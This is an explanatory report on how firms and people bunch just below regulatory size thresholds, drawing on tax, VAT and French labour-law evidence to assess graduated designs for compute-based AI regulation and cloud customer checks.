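# Bunching below regulatory size thresholds and graduated designs for AI compute tiers

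## Compute tiers, thresholds and how bunching is measured

Many laws apply only above a certain size, called a threshold. A shop whose sales pass a set amount must register for value added tax, and a French firm that hires its fiftieth worker takes on duties that smaller firms don't have. Crossing a threshold brings expense or extra work, so some people and firms stay just below it. This causes bunching, which means there are more firms, people or transactions just below the threshold than there would be without it. Economists have measured bunching in tax returns, payrolls and bank balance sheets.

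AI regulation now has its own thresholds, most of them based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under some proposals, cloud companies would also look more closely at customers who rent large numbers of processors. Such a scheme sorts customers into compute tiers, which are ranges of computing volume, each with its own obligations. Whether AI developers would bunch just below the edge of a tier is an open question, and most of the relevant evidence comes from older thresholds in other fields.

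### Training compute and the cloud

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

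In a worked example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A thousand A100s would therefore take about a year at full rated speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and longer in practice because real training runs fall short of that speed.

No standard method exists for counting training compute, so two people can honestly reach different totals for the same model. The main dispute is whether to count the work that follows pre-training, the large initial run on broad data. A recital of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent more compute. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics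 model, was about 14 per cent. They also cite estimates that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, which seems to favour counting that work. Their percentages date from 2024, and the case for leaving out later stages of training weakens as developers use more compute on them. The choice of method can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training is below a threshold of 10²⁵ if only pre-training counts, but above it if fine-tuning adds 10 per cent and is included.

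Few developers need to own chips, because they can rent them from cloud providers. Under infrastructure as a service, a provider rents out processing, storage and networks, and the customer runs whatever software it likes on them. The provider can record how many chips a customer used and for how long, and from this calculate the most FLOP the customer could have used. These records alone do not show whether the chips trained a model, answered users' questions or simulated the weather.

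Still, an outside party holds a record of the volume of compute, which is one reason proposals tie customer checks to it. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best first filter available. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. More compute also costs more, so university groups and small firms mostly fall below the threshold without any special exemption.

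Heim and Koessler propose that exceeding a compute threshold should trigger notification and further scrutiny, and that tests of the model's capabilities should help determine which safeguards it needs. They do not claim that compute measures danger, since some large models are harmless and some small ones are dangerous.

They also count resistance to circumvention among the advantages of compute, arguing that a developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold generally ends up with a less capable and so less risky model. This is true for a given architecture and training algorithm. But algorithms improve, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better ones contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer who stays at the same FLOP total for three years gains as much as from sixteen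 times the compute. The argument also doesn't apply to a developer who trains the full model and conceals part of the total.

### Cloud customer checks in late 2026

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), drew on two presidential orders. An order of January 2021 called for the identity checks, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for a report to the government whenever a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

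*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, proposed identity checks that had little to do with size. Before opening an account, a provider would collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses from any foreign customer. It would also identify whoever controls a corporate customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The definition of the service included free trials. Only the training report depended on the model, and Commerce left the technical conditions to later rules, so the model definition contains no FLOP figure.

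Commerce has not finalised the proposal, as far as public trackers show. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and in spring 2026 Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* listed no later step. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but did not affect the 2021 order on identity checks.

Congress has two bills on the same problem. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, regulate remote use of controlled chips. The Bureau had not regarded cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The milder Cloud Security Act, which two members introduced in June, would allow cloud providers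 to report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a push for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill.

The Bureau has meanwhile used its control over chip exports to issue an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until January. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under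 a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provided that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Total processing performance measures capacity. It is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so the Bureau's threshold is equivalent to about 2,400 A100s. At full speed, those chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months, and a limit on capacity doesn't restrict how long they run. A customer could therefore stay below the Bureau's threshold and still train a model above the EU's.

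Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that this rule requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres whether any of their customers come from the restricted countries. Under the reading in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data centre withholds this information.

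The EU instead places the duties that follow from its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on the model's developer, whoever owns the chips. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that also uses training compute as one criterion for "critical AI". None of these measures sets up cloud customer checks that increase with cumulative training compute. Such a system is still only a proposal, and its details would determine how strongly it pushes developers to stay small.

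### Notches and kinks

Suppose a firm earns 1,000 dollars a year from each machine it runs, and a rule that costs 50,000 dollars a year to comply with applies to firms with 100 or more machines. With 99 machines the firm earns 99,000 dollars. With 100 it earns 50,000 after compliance costs. It needs 149 machines to earn 99,000 again, so it is worse off at any size from 100 to 148 than at 99. A threshold where the total cost jumps is called a notch, or cliff. The November rule is a notch because the whole licence requirement takes effect above 12,000,000 units.

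If the lump sum is replaced with a charge of 200 dollars on the hundredth machine and on each one after it, the hundredth machine brings in 800 dollars instead of 1,000, and the firm's earnings rise from 99,000 to 99,800. This is a kink, because the cost of each further unit goes up but the total does not jump. Kinks cause some bunching too, because in most businesses each extra machine earns less than the one before. A firm whose hundredth machine would bring in just 150 dollars would buy it only if there were no charge. But a kink does not create a range of sizes that firms have to skip, so fewer firms should bunch below a kink than below a notch of comparable cost.

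### The bin-counting estimate

A cluster of cases just below a threshold shows little about the threshold's effect unless we know how many cases would have been there anyway. The distribution of sizes that would exist without the threshold is called the counterfactual distribution. Economists can't observe it, so they estimate it from cases far enough from the threshold that the rule barely affects them.

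They sort all cases into bins of equal width, say five machines each, and count the cases in every bin. Then they mark off a window around the threshold where they expect the rule to have distorted the counts, and fit a smooth curve to the bins outside it. The curve is usually a polynomial, so that the count *n* in a bin at size *x* is

*n*(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *error*

Only the bins outside the window determine the curve's coefficients. Extending the curve through the window gives the expected count in each bin there. Bunching, *B*, is the observed count minus the expected count, summed over the part of the window below the threshold. Missing mass, *M*, is the expected count minus the observed count, summed over the part above.

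Suppose the curve gives 100 firms just below the line and 100 just above it, while the records show 160 and 45. Then *B* = 160 − 100 = 60 and *M* = 100 − 45 = 55. There are 60 per cent more firms just below the line than the curve gives, and 55 per cent of those expected just above it are missing. *B* and *M* would be equal if every missing firm had moved to just below the line. A count of about 100 varies by 10 or so by chance, so a gap of five means little here, though it could also mean that a few firms came down from beyond the top of the window. With a notch, researchers often set that top edge by extending the window upward until the shortfall equals the excess.

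In the notch example, no firm that knew the rule and could freely adjust would run between 100 and 148 machines. Firms that remain in such a range, like the 45 that stayed put, may not know about the rule, may have contracts they cannot end, or may be growing to a much larger size. Bunching can therefore be modest even when the incentive is strong, if adjustment is slow or costly.

A kink leaves little visible gap in the distribution above the threshold, because firms throughout the upper range each scale back slightly and the shortfall is spread over many bins. The estimate therefore relies on the excess of firms at the threshold.

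### Real responses, reporting responses and splitting

The arithmetic does not show how the 60 extra firms ended up below the threshold. Some may have bought fewer machines (a real response), some may run 110 machines but declare 99 (a reporting response), and others may have divided one business into parts that each fall below the threshold (splitting).

A regulator needs to know whether bunching reflects a real response or a reporting response, because the harm and the remedy differ. In AI training, a real response means a smaller run. Society loses the benefits of the larger model but, by Heim and Koessler's reasoning, also avoids much of its risk. In a reporting response, the developer still trains the full-size model, but it escapes the regulator's scrutiny. The remedy is a second record that the developer does not control, such as the cloud provider's meter.

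Splitting a computation across accounts is harder to catch by audit, because the figure for each account may be true even though the total is as large as before. Catching it requires adding the parts together. The November rule does this for capacity by counting across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) points out that a distributed cloud can still come within the rule.

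Splitting can also distort the estimate. With a threshold of 100 machines, if a firm with 110 becomes two firms with 55 each, one case disappears from just above the threshold and two appear far below it, where the curve includes them as ordinary small firms, so *M* comes out larger than *B*. If a firm with 190 machines becomes two firms with 95 each, two cases appear just below the threshold and one disappears from far above it, so *B* comes out larger than *M*. A clear mismatch between *B* and *M* is a reason to look for splitting but does not prove it.

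### Other explanations for a crowd

Legislators tend to set thresholds at round numbers, and people filling in forms tend to report them. If a rule applies only to firms with more than 100 machines, firms that write "100" without counting carefully will look as if they are bunching below the threshold. If the rule applies from 100 upward, the same answers fall just above the threshold and hide real bunching. Researchers test for this by looking at other round numbers where no rule begins, or at the same number in the years before the rule existed.

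Small samples are a harder problem. If 10 cases are expected and 16 are seen, the excess is again 60 per cent, but a count of about ten varies by around three through chance, so an excess of six is weak evidence. With 100 expected and 160 seen, the excess is six times the chance variation. Few developers can afford very large training runs, so a register of runs near 10²⁵ FLOP would probably resemble the smaller sample. Heim and Koessler also estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a curve from one year's runs is a poor guide to the next. If the law requires reports only from developers above the line, the regulator has no count below it and cannot calculate *B*.

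Some rules also share a threshold. When a tax, a reporting duty and a labour rule all begin at the same number of employees, the excess of firms just below that number reflects their combined effect, and a researcher who attributes it to one rule will overstate that rule's effect. Separating their effects requires a year in which only one rule changed, or a region where only one applies.

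## Income tax and VAT thresholds

Tax records are useful for testing whether people bunch less at a kink, where only the rate on further income rises, than at a notch, where the whole bill jumps. They can also show whether bunching disappears when a government softens the jump. Tax schedules contain both kinks and notches, and the tax office has a figure for everyone who files. The evidence from income tax is fairly clear, but the evidence from value added tax (VAT) is messier, partly because many small firms register for it when they don't have to.

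### Kinks in the United States and Denmark

Most income taxes have kinks, because each higher rate applies only to income above its threshold. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, searched US tax returns for bunching at these points and found it at only two. One was the income at which people start to owe income tax. The other was the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, where this payment to low earners stops growing with their earnings.

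All of the bunching at the credit's kink came from self-employed people. They report their own income, whereas employers report employees' wages to the tax office, and Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern. Because the credit grows with declared income below the kink, people can even gain by declaring more than they earned. Self-employed people also have more control over their hours, so some of the bunching may reflect real changes in work, but misreporting income is the easiest way to reach the kink.

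Wage earners might fail to bunch because tax rates matter little to them, or because they can't easily change their hours. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) used Danish tax records to investigate the second possibility. In their model, employers set the hours for each job, and a worker who wants different hours has to search for another job. The search may be worthwhile only if the kink is large. Employers also design jobs around what many workers want, so a kink that affects many workers can change the jobs on offer.

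Economists express responsiveness as an elasticity, here the percentage change in income when the share a person keeps of each extra dollar changes by 1 per cent. If everyone could adjust freely, small and large kinks should give about the same elasticity. In Denmark, larger kinks and kinks that affected more workers gave higher elasticities. Adjustment costs would produce this pattern, so a small kink with no bunching is weak evidence that people don't care about the tax.

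Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, conclude from the US and Danish work that only very sharp and visible kinks cause bunching, and that even these cause only a modest response. They think this is probably because people gain little by adjusting to a kink. A worker who earns 2 per cent more than they would choose to under the new rate loses very little by not adjusting, so even a small effort to change jobs or read the tax code would outweigh the loss.

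### Notches in Pakistan

Kleven and Waseem studied a tax with much larger incentives. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate, which rose at each bracket. A self-employed person who earned 500,000 rupees, roughly 6,000 to 8,000 dollars at the time, paid 10 per cent. Earning one more rupee raised the rate to 12.5 per cent on the whole income and added 12,500 rupees to the tax. A person taxed at 12.5 per cent keeps 87.5 per cent of any extra income, so they had to earn another 12,500 / 0.875 = 14,286 rupees to restore their take-home pay. Anyone who earned between 500,000 and 514,286 rupees would have taken home more by earning exactly 500,000. Economists call this a dominated range, and in theory no one's income should fall within it.

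The dominated range was far from empty. Kleven and Waseem published the final version of their study in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*. Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, sets out the figures from about four million returns for 2006 to 2009. For each notch, he and Kleven used the bin-counting method to estimate the share of people who stayed in the dominated range, dividing the number found there by the number expected.

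| Group | Notch (rupees) | Width of dominated range (rupees) | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 200,000 | 2,105 | 53% |
| Self-employed | 300,000 | 8,108 | 68% |
| Self-employed | 400,000 | 11,111 | 71% |
| Self-employed | 500,000 | 14,286 | 51% |
| Self-employed | 600,000 | 17,647 | 86% |
| Wage earners | 400,000 | 4,145 | 91% |
| Wage earners | 500,000 | 5,236 | 89% |
| Wage earners | 600,000 | 9,574 | 91% |
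| Wage earners | 700,000 | 11,351 | 87% |

These figures exclude people who declared their income in whole thousands. About 60 per cent of the self-employed did so, and every notch is at a round number. When Kleven and Waseem included these people and corrected for rounding, the overall pattern stayed the same.

Even though so many people did not move, there was clear bunching below every notch. Among the self-employed, the excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number of people expected from the curve in one 500-rupee bin. Among wage earners, whose notches were smaller, it was 0.3 to 0.8 times that number.

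Many wage earners seem to have stayed in the dominated ranges because their contracts fixed their hours and pay. Other people apparently misunderstood the tax. Among self-employed people in a dominated range, about 15 to 30 per cent filed a return on which the tax didn't match the declared income, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of those just below a notch. Of the self-employed in the table's sample who filed every year, 4.3 per cent were in a dominated range in 2006 and 3.6 per cent in 2009, but only about 0.1 per cent were in one in every year from 2006 to 2009. Over the same period, the share just below a notch rose from 25 to 32 per cent. So a count taken soon after a notch is introduced probably understates the eventual bunching.

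Kleven and Waseem used the share who stayed to estimate how much bunching there would be if everyone could adjust. They divided the observed bunching, *B*, by (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share who stayed. At 600,000 rupees, 86 per cent of the self-employed stayed, so full adjustment would mean about seven times as much bunching. At 500,000 rupees, it would mean about twice as much. The corrected amounts were almost the same at the different notches, which suggests that the notches differed mainly in how many people could respond.

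The correction assumes that people further above the notch are as likely to be stuck as people in the dominated range. People further up have less to gain from moving, so more of them may stay where they are, and Kleven and Waseem therefore treat the result as a lower bound. The share who stayed was almost the same in the lower half of the dominated range as in the whole range, which supports the assumption close to the notch but does not test it further up.

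The resulting elasticities are small. For the self-employed, the lower-bound estimates mostly fall between 0.05 and 0.15, and for wage earners they are generally about 0.05 or less. With an elasticity of 0.1, a person who keeps 10 per cent less of each extra rupee cuts their income by only about 1 per cent.

People this insensitive to a slope can still respond strongly to a jump. Kleven and Waseem's model has a simple rule for income: it is proportional to the share kept of the last rupee, raised to the power of the elasticity *e*. If a kink at income *z* reduces the share kept from *k*₁ to *k*₂, it draws in everyone who would otherwise have earned between *z* and

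*z* × (*k*₁ / *k*₂)*ᵉ*

Suppose the 12.5 per cent rate had applied only to income above 500,000 rupees, creating a kink instead of a notch. With *e* = 0.1, people would move down to the threshold from incomes up to 500,000 × (0.9 / 0.875)^0.1, or about 501,400 rupees, which is a band of 1,400 rupees. The notch gives everyone in a band of 14,286 rupees a reason to move even if *e* is zero, so it draws people from a range at least ten times as wide as the kink would for the same rise in the rate.

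There is also some evidence on how wage earners got below the line. In the 2012 version of their paper, Kleven and Waseem compared bunching in taxable income, which includes items that people declare themselves, with bunching in the wages that employers reported. The bunching in wages was about two-thirds as large, and they interpret it as a real change in earnings rather than in reporting. The split is approximate because an employer and an employee could have agreed on a false figure. The self-employed had no employer reports to compare.

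Pakistan also had a notch based on the source of income. Anyone who got at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it. For people near this threshold, crossing it raised the tax rate by about 6 percentage points on average. More people than expected had a self-employment share just below 50 per cent, and fewer than expected had a share between 50 and about 87 per cent. Waseem's data can't show whether people gave up self-employed work or relabelled the income.

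### What happened when Pakistan softened the jump

In 2008 Pakistan changed its income tax schedule for wage earners, which allowed a direct test of whether softening a notch removes bunching. The government kept the old calculation but added an alternative at each cutoff, and people could pay whichever amount was lower. It also moved the cutoffs to higher incomes.

The alternative added a high percentage of income above the cutoff to the tax due at the cutoff. Suppose the ordinary rate on all income rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent at 500,000 rupees, and the alternative takes 32.5 per cent of everything above 500,000. The tax at the cutoff is 50,000 rupees. Above the cutoff, the alternative gives a lower tax until income reaches 562,500, where both calculations give about 70,300. Within that range, a person keeps 67.5 per cent of each extra rupee, so earning more always raises after-tax income.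 The real percentages ranged from 20 to 60. The alternative replaced each notch with a kink at the cutoff and a reverse kink further up, where the rate on extra income fell again.

Kleven and Waseem found that bunching disappeared at the old cutoffs within the first year, except for a little at 500,000 rupees. That cutoff had been both a tax notch and the income below which many wage earners didn't have to file a return, and the reform kept the filing exemption. The slight bunching at the new kinks was too small to distinguish from chance.

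This is the most direct evidence in the tax literature described here that a softer threshold causes less bunching, but it has limits. Wage earners had the least room to adjust of any group, and Kleven and Waseem had only one year of data under the new rules, so more bunching at the kinks could have developed later. The new system was also hard to follow. About a fifth of those who would have paid less under the alternative still used the old calculation, and some of the slight bunching at the kinks looked like a response to a notch that no longer existed.

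A kink can cause heavy bunching when people can easily respond to it. *Production versus revenue efficiency with limited tax capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) studies a minimum tax on Pakistani companies. A company paid either 35 per cent of its profit or 0.5 per cent of its turnover, whichever was more, and the two amounts were equal when profit was 1.43 per cent of turnover. Above that point, each extra rupee of declared costs saved 0.35 rupees in tax, but below it extra costs saved nothing. A company that was inventing costs therefore had a reason to stop when its declared profit fell to 1.43 per cent of turnover.

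Waseem reports an excess at this kink of 4.44 times the average bin in the curve. The government suspended the turnover tax in 2008, and that year the excess was 0.02. In 2010 the tax was in force again at double the rate, and the bunching appeared at the new kink, where profit was 2.86 per cent of turnover. The size of the excess depends considerably on how many bins are left out of the fit. Leaving out four on each side of the kink gives 4.44 and leaving out one gives 1.83, but the choice of bins does not explain why the bunching moved with the kink.

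Companies had little incentive to change real production at this kink, because a tax of 0.5 per cent barely affects what they earn from another sale. Real changes in output could explain all the bunching only if the elasticity of output were about 133, which is far too high to be plausible, so most of the bunching must have come from false accounts. Companies only had to change an entry in their books, and they bunched far more than wage earners, who would have had to change their jobs and hardly bunched at kinks.

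### The dispute over what bunching at a kink measures

Blomquist, Newey and co-authors pointed out that estimating an elasticity from the number of people who bunch at a kink requires an assumption that can't be tested with the data. The formula for the band of people whom a kink draws in shows why the assumption is needed.

Suppose people keep all of each extra dollar they earn up to 100,000 dollars and 80 cents of each dollar above that, and 600 people bunch at the kink. If there would have been 100 people per 1,000 dollars of income without the kink, the 600 came from a band 6,000 dollars wide. The elasticity *e* then solves (1 / 0.8)ᵉ = 1.06, so it is 0.26. If there would have been only 50 people per 1,000 dollars, the band was 12,000 dollars wide and the elasticity is 0.51. With 200 people per 1,000 dollars, the elasticity is 0.13.

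Nobody can see which density is right, because everyone from the band is now at the kink. The usual method fills the gap with a smooth curve, but nothing in the data rules out a dip or a bump there, so the same 600 bunchers are consistent with a wide range of elasticities.

One reply is to report how much the estimate changes with the assumption. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) did this for the Earned Income Tax Credit. Their estimates were robust for unmarried self-employed people but depended on the specific assumption for married ones. The objection therefore matters much more in some cases than in others, and a reader can't tell which kind of case it is from a single estimate based on a single curve.

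Notches provide more information than kinks. If people can adjust freely, a notch leaves a gap above the threshold, and the gap's upper end depends on their elasticity. Kleven and Waseem argue that estimating the elasticity from a notch therefore requires weaker assumptions than estimating it from a kink. In practice, people who cannot adjust fill much of the gap, so the estimate depends on the assumed number of such people.

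Data from a year without the threshold also help, because they show roughly what the part of the distribution hidden by bunching looks like. Pakistan's company tax had such a year in 2008. Researchers can then use actual counts instead of guessing the shape of the curve, but the comparison works only if companies were otherwise similar in both periods.

Despite this objection, researchers can still show that bunching exists and that it appears and disappears with a rule. But predictions for a kink of a different size or in a different place become uncertain, because they depend on the elasticity.

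### Who registers for UK VAT and who avoids it

The UK's VAT threshold is a notch for some firms, while others benefit from registering. A registered firm adds VAT to its prices and passes the money to the government, but it can reclaim the VAT it pays on purchases. An unregistered firm can neither charge VAT nor reclaim it.

Suppose a hairdresser has 84,000 pounds of sales, all to the public, and buys supplies for 10,000 pounds plus 2,000 pounds of VAT. If she registers for VAT and can't raise her prices, she owes a sixth of her takings, 14,000 pounds, in VAT at the 20 per cent rate. She reclaims 2,000 pounds, so registering leaves her 12,000 pounds worse off, which gives her a strong reason to stay below the threshold. A workshop with the same sales makes fittings for large shops, which reclaim the 20 per cent VAT it adds to its invoices. If the workshop buys materials for 40,000 pounds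 plus 8,000 pounds of VAT, registering saves it 8,000 pounds, so it would register at any size.

Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, found both kinds of behaviour in UK records. They linked VAT returns with company tax records for 968,353 companies between April 2004 and April 2015, when the threshold rose from 58,000 to 81,000 pounds. On average, 43 per cent of the companies below the threshold had registered voluntarily. About half of those registered below it in the first year were still registered and below it three years later, and more than a third were after five years. Liu and colleagues tested whether companies stayed registered through inertia and found that this explained only part of the pattern.

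Companies clearly bunched just below the threshold. The excess was 1.36 times the average number of companies in a 1,000-pound band of turnover. The threshold rose with inflation every year, and companies bunched below it every year. They didn't cluster at round numbers, so rounding is an unlikely explanation.

Liu and colleagues built a model to explain how both can happen in the same industry. In it, a firm decides by a number *T*, which works out as its profit if it registers divided by its profit if it doesn't:

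*T* = (1 − *d*) × (1 + *c*)*ᵉ*⁻¹

Here *d* is the share of demand that the firm loses when VAT makes its goods more expensive for consumers, *c* is the proportion by which unreclaimed VAT raises an unregistered firm's costs, and *e* is now how strongly customers react to prices. Suppose VAT is 20 per cent, *e* is 2 and purchases make up half of costs, so that *c* is 0.1. A firm that sells only to consumers loses 31 per cent of its demand if it registers, so *T* is 0.69 × 1.1 = 0.76 and registration cuts its profit by about a quarter. A firm that sells only to registered businesses loses no demand, so *T* is 1.1 and registration raises its profit by a tenth. Firms with *T* of at least 1 register at any size, and those with *T* below 1 have a reason to bunch.

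The model predicts that firms are more likely to register voluntarily if they sell less to consumers, spend more on purchases and face less competition, since strong competition makes it harder to pass the tax on. The records were consistent with all three predictions. A typical difference between firms (one standard deviation) in any one of these characteristics was associated with a difference of 4 to 5 percentage points in the probability of registering voluntarily.

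Bunching followed the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues used the same characteristics to separate companies that were likely to register voluntarily from those that weren't. Among the unlikely ones, the bunching estimate rose from 0.5 in the quartile with the smallest share of consumer sales to about 1.4 in the quartile with the largest, and it reached 1.7 in the most competitive industries. Among the likely ones, it stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 regardless of who their customers were.

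The evidence on customers is weaker than the evidence on purchases or competition. Liu and colleagues knew the share of sales to consumers only for whole industries. When they followed the same companies over time and included all three characteristics, the effect of consumer sales disappeared. They explain that this share changes slowly, so there is little change to measure over a few years. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends on differences between industries.

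The estimate of 1.36 is probably too low for the firms that care about the threshold, because it averages them with firms that register voluntarily and ignore it. The turnover in company tax records also differs slightly from the turnover that counts for VAT, which makes the bunching look less sharp. Liu and colleagues found some signs of underreporting, but couldn't separate companies that really sold less from those that hid sales. Their data also leave out unregistered sole traders and partnerships, such as a self-employed hairdresser who kept her sales below the threshold.

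### Compliance costs in Finland and splitting in Japan

Phasing in a tax reduces bunching at a threshold only if people are avoiding the tax itself. Finland set its VAT threshold at 8,500 euros of sales and had a relief that phased the tax in above it. Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2019) used the relief to separate the effect of the tax from the effect of the work of complying with it. Suppose a firm just above the threshold owes almost no tax after the relief, but has to keep VAT accounts and file returns that take up 500 euros' worth of its owner's time. The relief has turned the tax into a kink, but the paperwork is still a notch. If firms were avoiding the tax rather than the paperwork, the relief should have removed most of the bunching.

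Finnish firms kept bunching despite the relief. Liu and colleagues say the Finnish study found substantial bunching, caused mainly by compliance costs. They expect these costs to matter less in the UK, where the threshold is about ten times as high and the VAT system is relatively simple. A cost of 500 euros is nearly 6 per cent of sales at the Finnish threshold but well under 1 per cent at the British one. The Finnish result therefore doesn't rule out a relief working in the UK, but it shows that a government has to know which cost causes the jump before it tries to smooth it.

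People in Pakistan and Finland stayed below the thresholds by limiting or underreporting their income or sales, while large firms in Japan appear to have split into smaller companies. When Japan introduced VAT in 1989, companies with sales up to 500 million yen could use a simplified calculation that often reduced their tax. Onji (2009) compared company sizes before and after the change and found more companies just below that limit afterwards, with evidence that large firms had divided to qualify.

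Such splitting would be hard to detect in the British data. Liu and colleagues removed companies that belonged to a VAT group, in which several companies under common control file one return. An owner who split a business to avoid VAT would be unlikely to register the parts as a group, so the parts could remain in the data as ordinary small companies. UK law allows the tax office to treat artificially separated businesses as one, but the office has to notice the connection first.

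### Proposals to smooth the UK threshold

In November 2017 the Office of Tax Simplification, then the Treasury's independent adviser, suggested that the government look at ways to smooth the VAT threshold. The Treasury asked for evidence the following year. In the October 2018 Budget the government kept the threshold at 85,000 pounds and postponed the question of smoothing until the terms of Britain's departure from the EU were clear.

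Smoothing would also have created problems of its own. If the hairdresser's sales and purchases both grew by a quarter, to 105,000 and 12,500 pounds, full VAT would cost her 17,500 − 2,500 = 15,000 pounds. A relief that phased this in between 85,000 and 105,000 pounds of sales would take 75 pence of each extra pound of sales, before she paid for supplies or income tax. She would have little reason to expand within that range. A wider band would lower the rate, but it would cost the government more and include more firms in the relief calculation. She would also face all the paperwork at 85,000 pounds, as Finnish firms did at their threshold, unless she could put off keeping VAT accounts until the top of the band.

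In April 2024 the government raised the threshold to 90,000 pounds and kept it as a notch.

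## France's 50-employee rule

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Economists disagree about how much these laws cost and whether the firms counted below the threshold are really that small. One team estimated that they cost France 3.4 per cent of its GDP. Another recounted firms' employees from social security records and found that the cluster of firms at 49 disappeared.

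### The duties and the peak at 49

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, which they revised in 2016, list the main duties that came with the fiftieth employee. The employer had to:

- set up a works council, an elected staff body with its own budget
- set up a committee on health, safety and working conditions
- accept a union representative if the workers wanted one
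- share profits with employees
- send the authorities detailed monthly reports on employment contracts
- accept higher liability for workplace accidents
- bear much higher costs when dismissing ten or more people at once
- carry out a formal professional assessment of every worker over 45

Some of these duties cost about the same at any size, while others, such as the council's budget, grow with the payroll. Firms could also lose small-business subsidies at or near 50 employees, so the duties were not the only reason to stay below the threshold.

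Firms declare their number of employees in an annex to their tax return. *L’impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés* (Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, 2010) reports that 1,602 firms declared 49 employees in their returns for 2005, and only 679 declared 50.

### How firm sizes imply a 2.3 per cent tax

In the model that Garicano and colleagues use, people differ in their talent for management. A better manager gets more out of the same workforce and so hires more people, but each extra worker adds less than the last because the manager's attention is limited. With *n* workers, a manager of talent *a* makes a profit of

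*a* × *n*ʳ − *w* × *n* with up to 49 workers, and

*a* × *n*ʳ − *t* × *w* × *n* − *F* with 50 or more.

Here *w* is the wage, and *r* determines how fast the value of an extra worker falls. Garicano and colleagues take *r* = 0.8 from earlier research. The duties multiply the cost of every worker by *t* and add a lump sum *F*. Because *t* applies to the whole workforce, not just workers after the forty-ninth, the threshold is a notch.

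Managers who would have employed fewer than 49 people can ignore the rule. The most talented managers exceed the threshold because staying small would cost them more than the duties do, but they hire fewer people than they otherwise would. Managers in between stop at 49. The most talented manager in this middle group earns the same profit at 49 as at the best size above the threshold, which Garicano and colleagues estimate at 59. Without the duties but at the same wage, that manager would have employed about 66 people.

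In the model, no firm has between 50 and 58 employees, but some real firms do, and the bulge below the threshold starts at about 46 instead of 49. Garicano and colleagues attribute these differences partly to measurement, since French laws count employees in several ways, and partly to the cost of hiring many people at once. A firm growing from 45 to 70 employees may therefore spend a year or two in the 50 to 58 range.

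Estimating a cost from these sizes requires knowing how firm sizes would be distributed without the rule. The estimate relies on a pattern found in many countries, called a power law: when the number of firms of each size is plotted against size, with both on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line. A lump-sum cost would produce a peak at 49 and a gap after it, but beyond the gap the line would continue much as before. A cost per worker makes every firm above the threshold smaller, so the whole line beyond the gap is lower. French manufacturing firms in 2000 showed such a drop, and *t* is calculated from its size.

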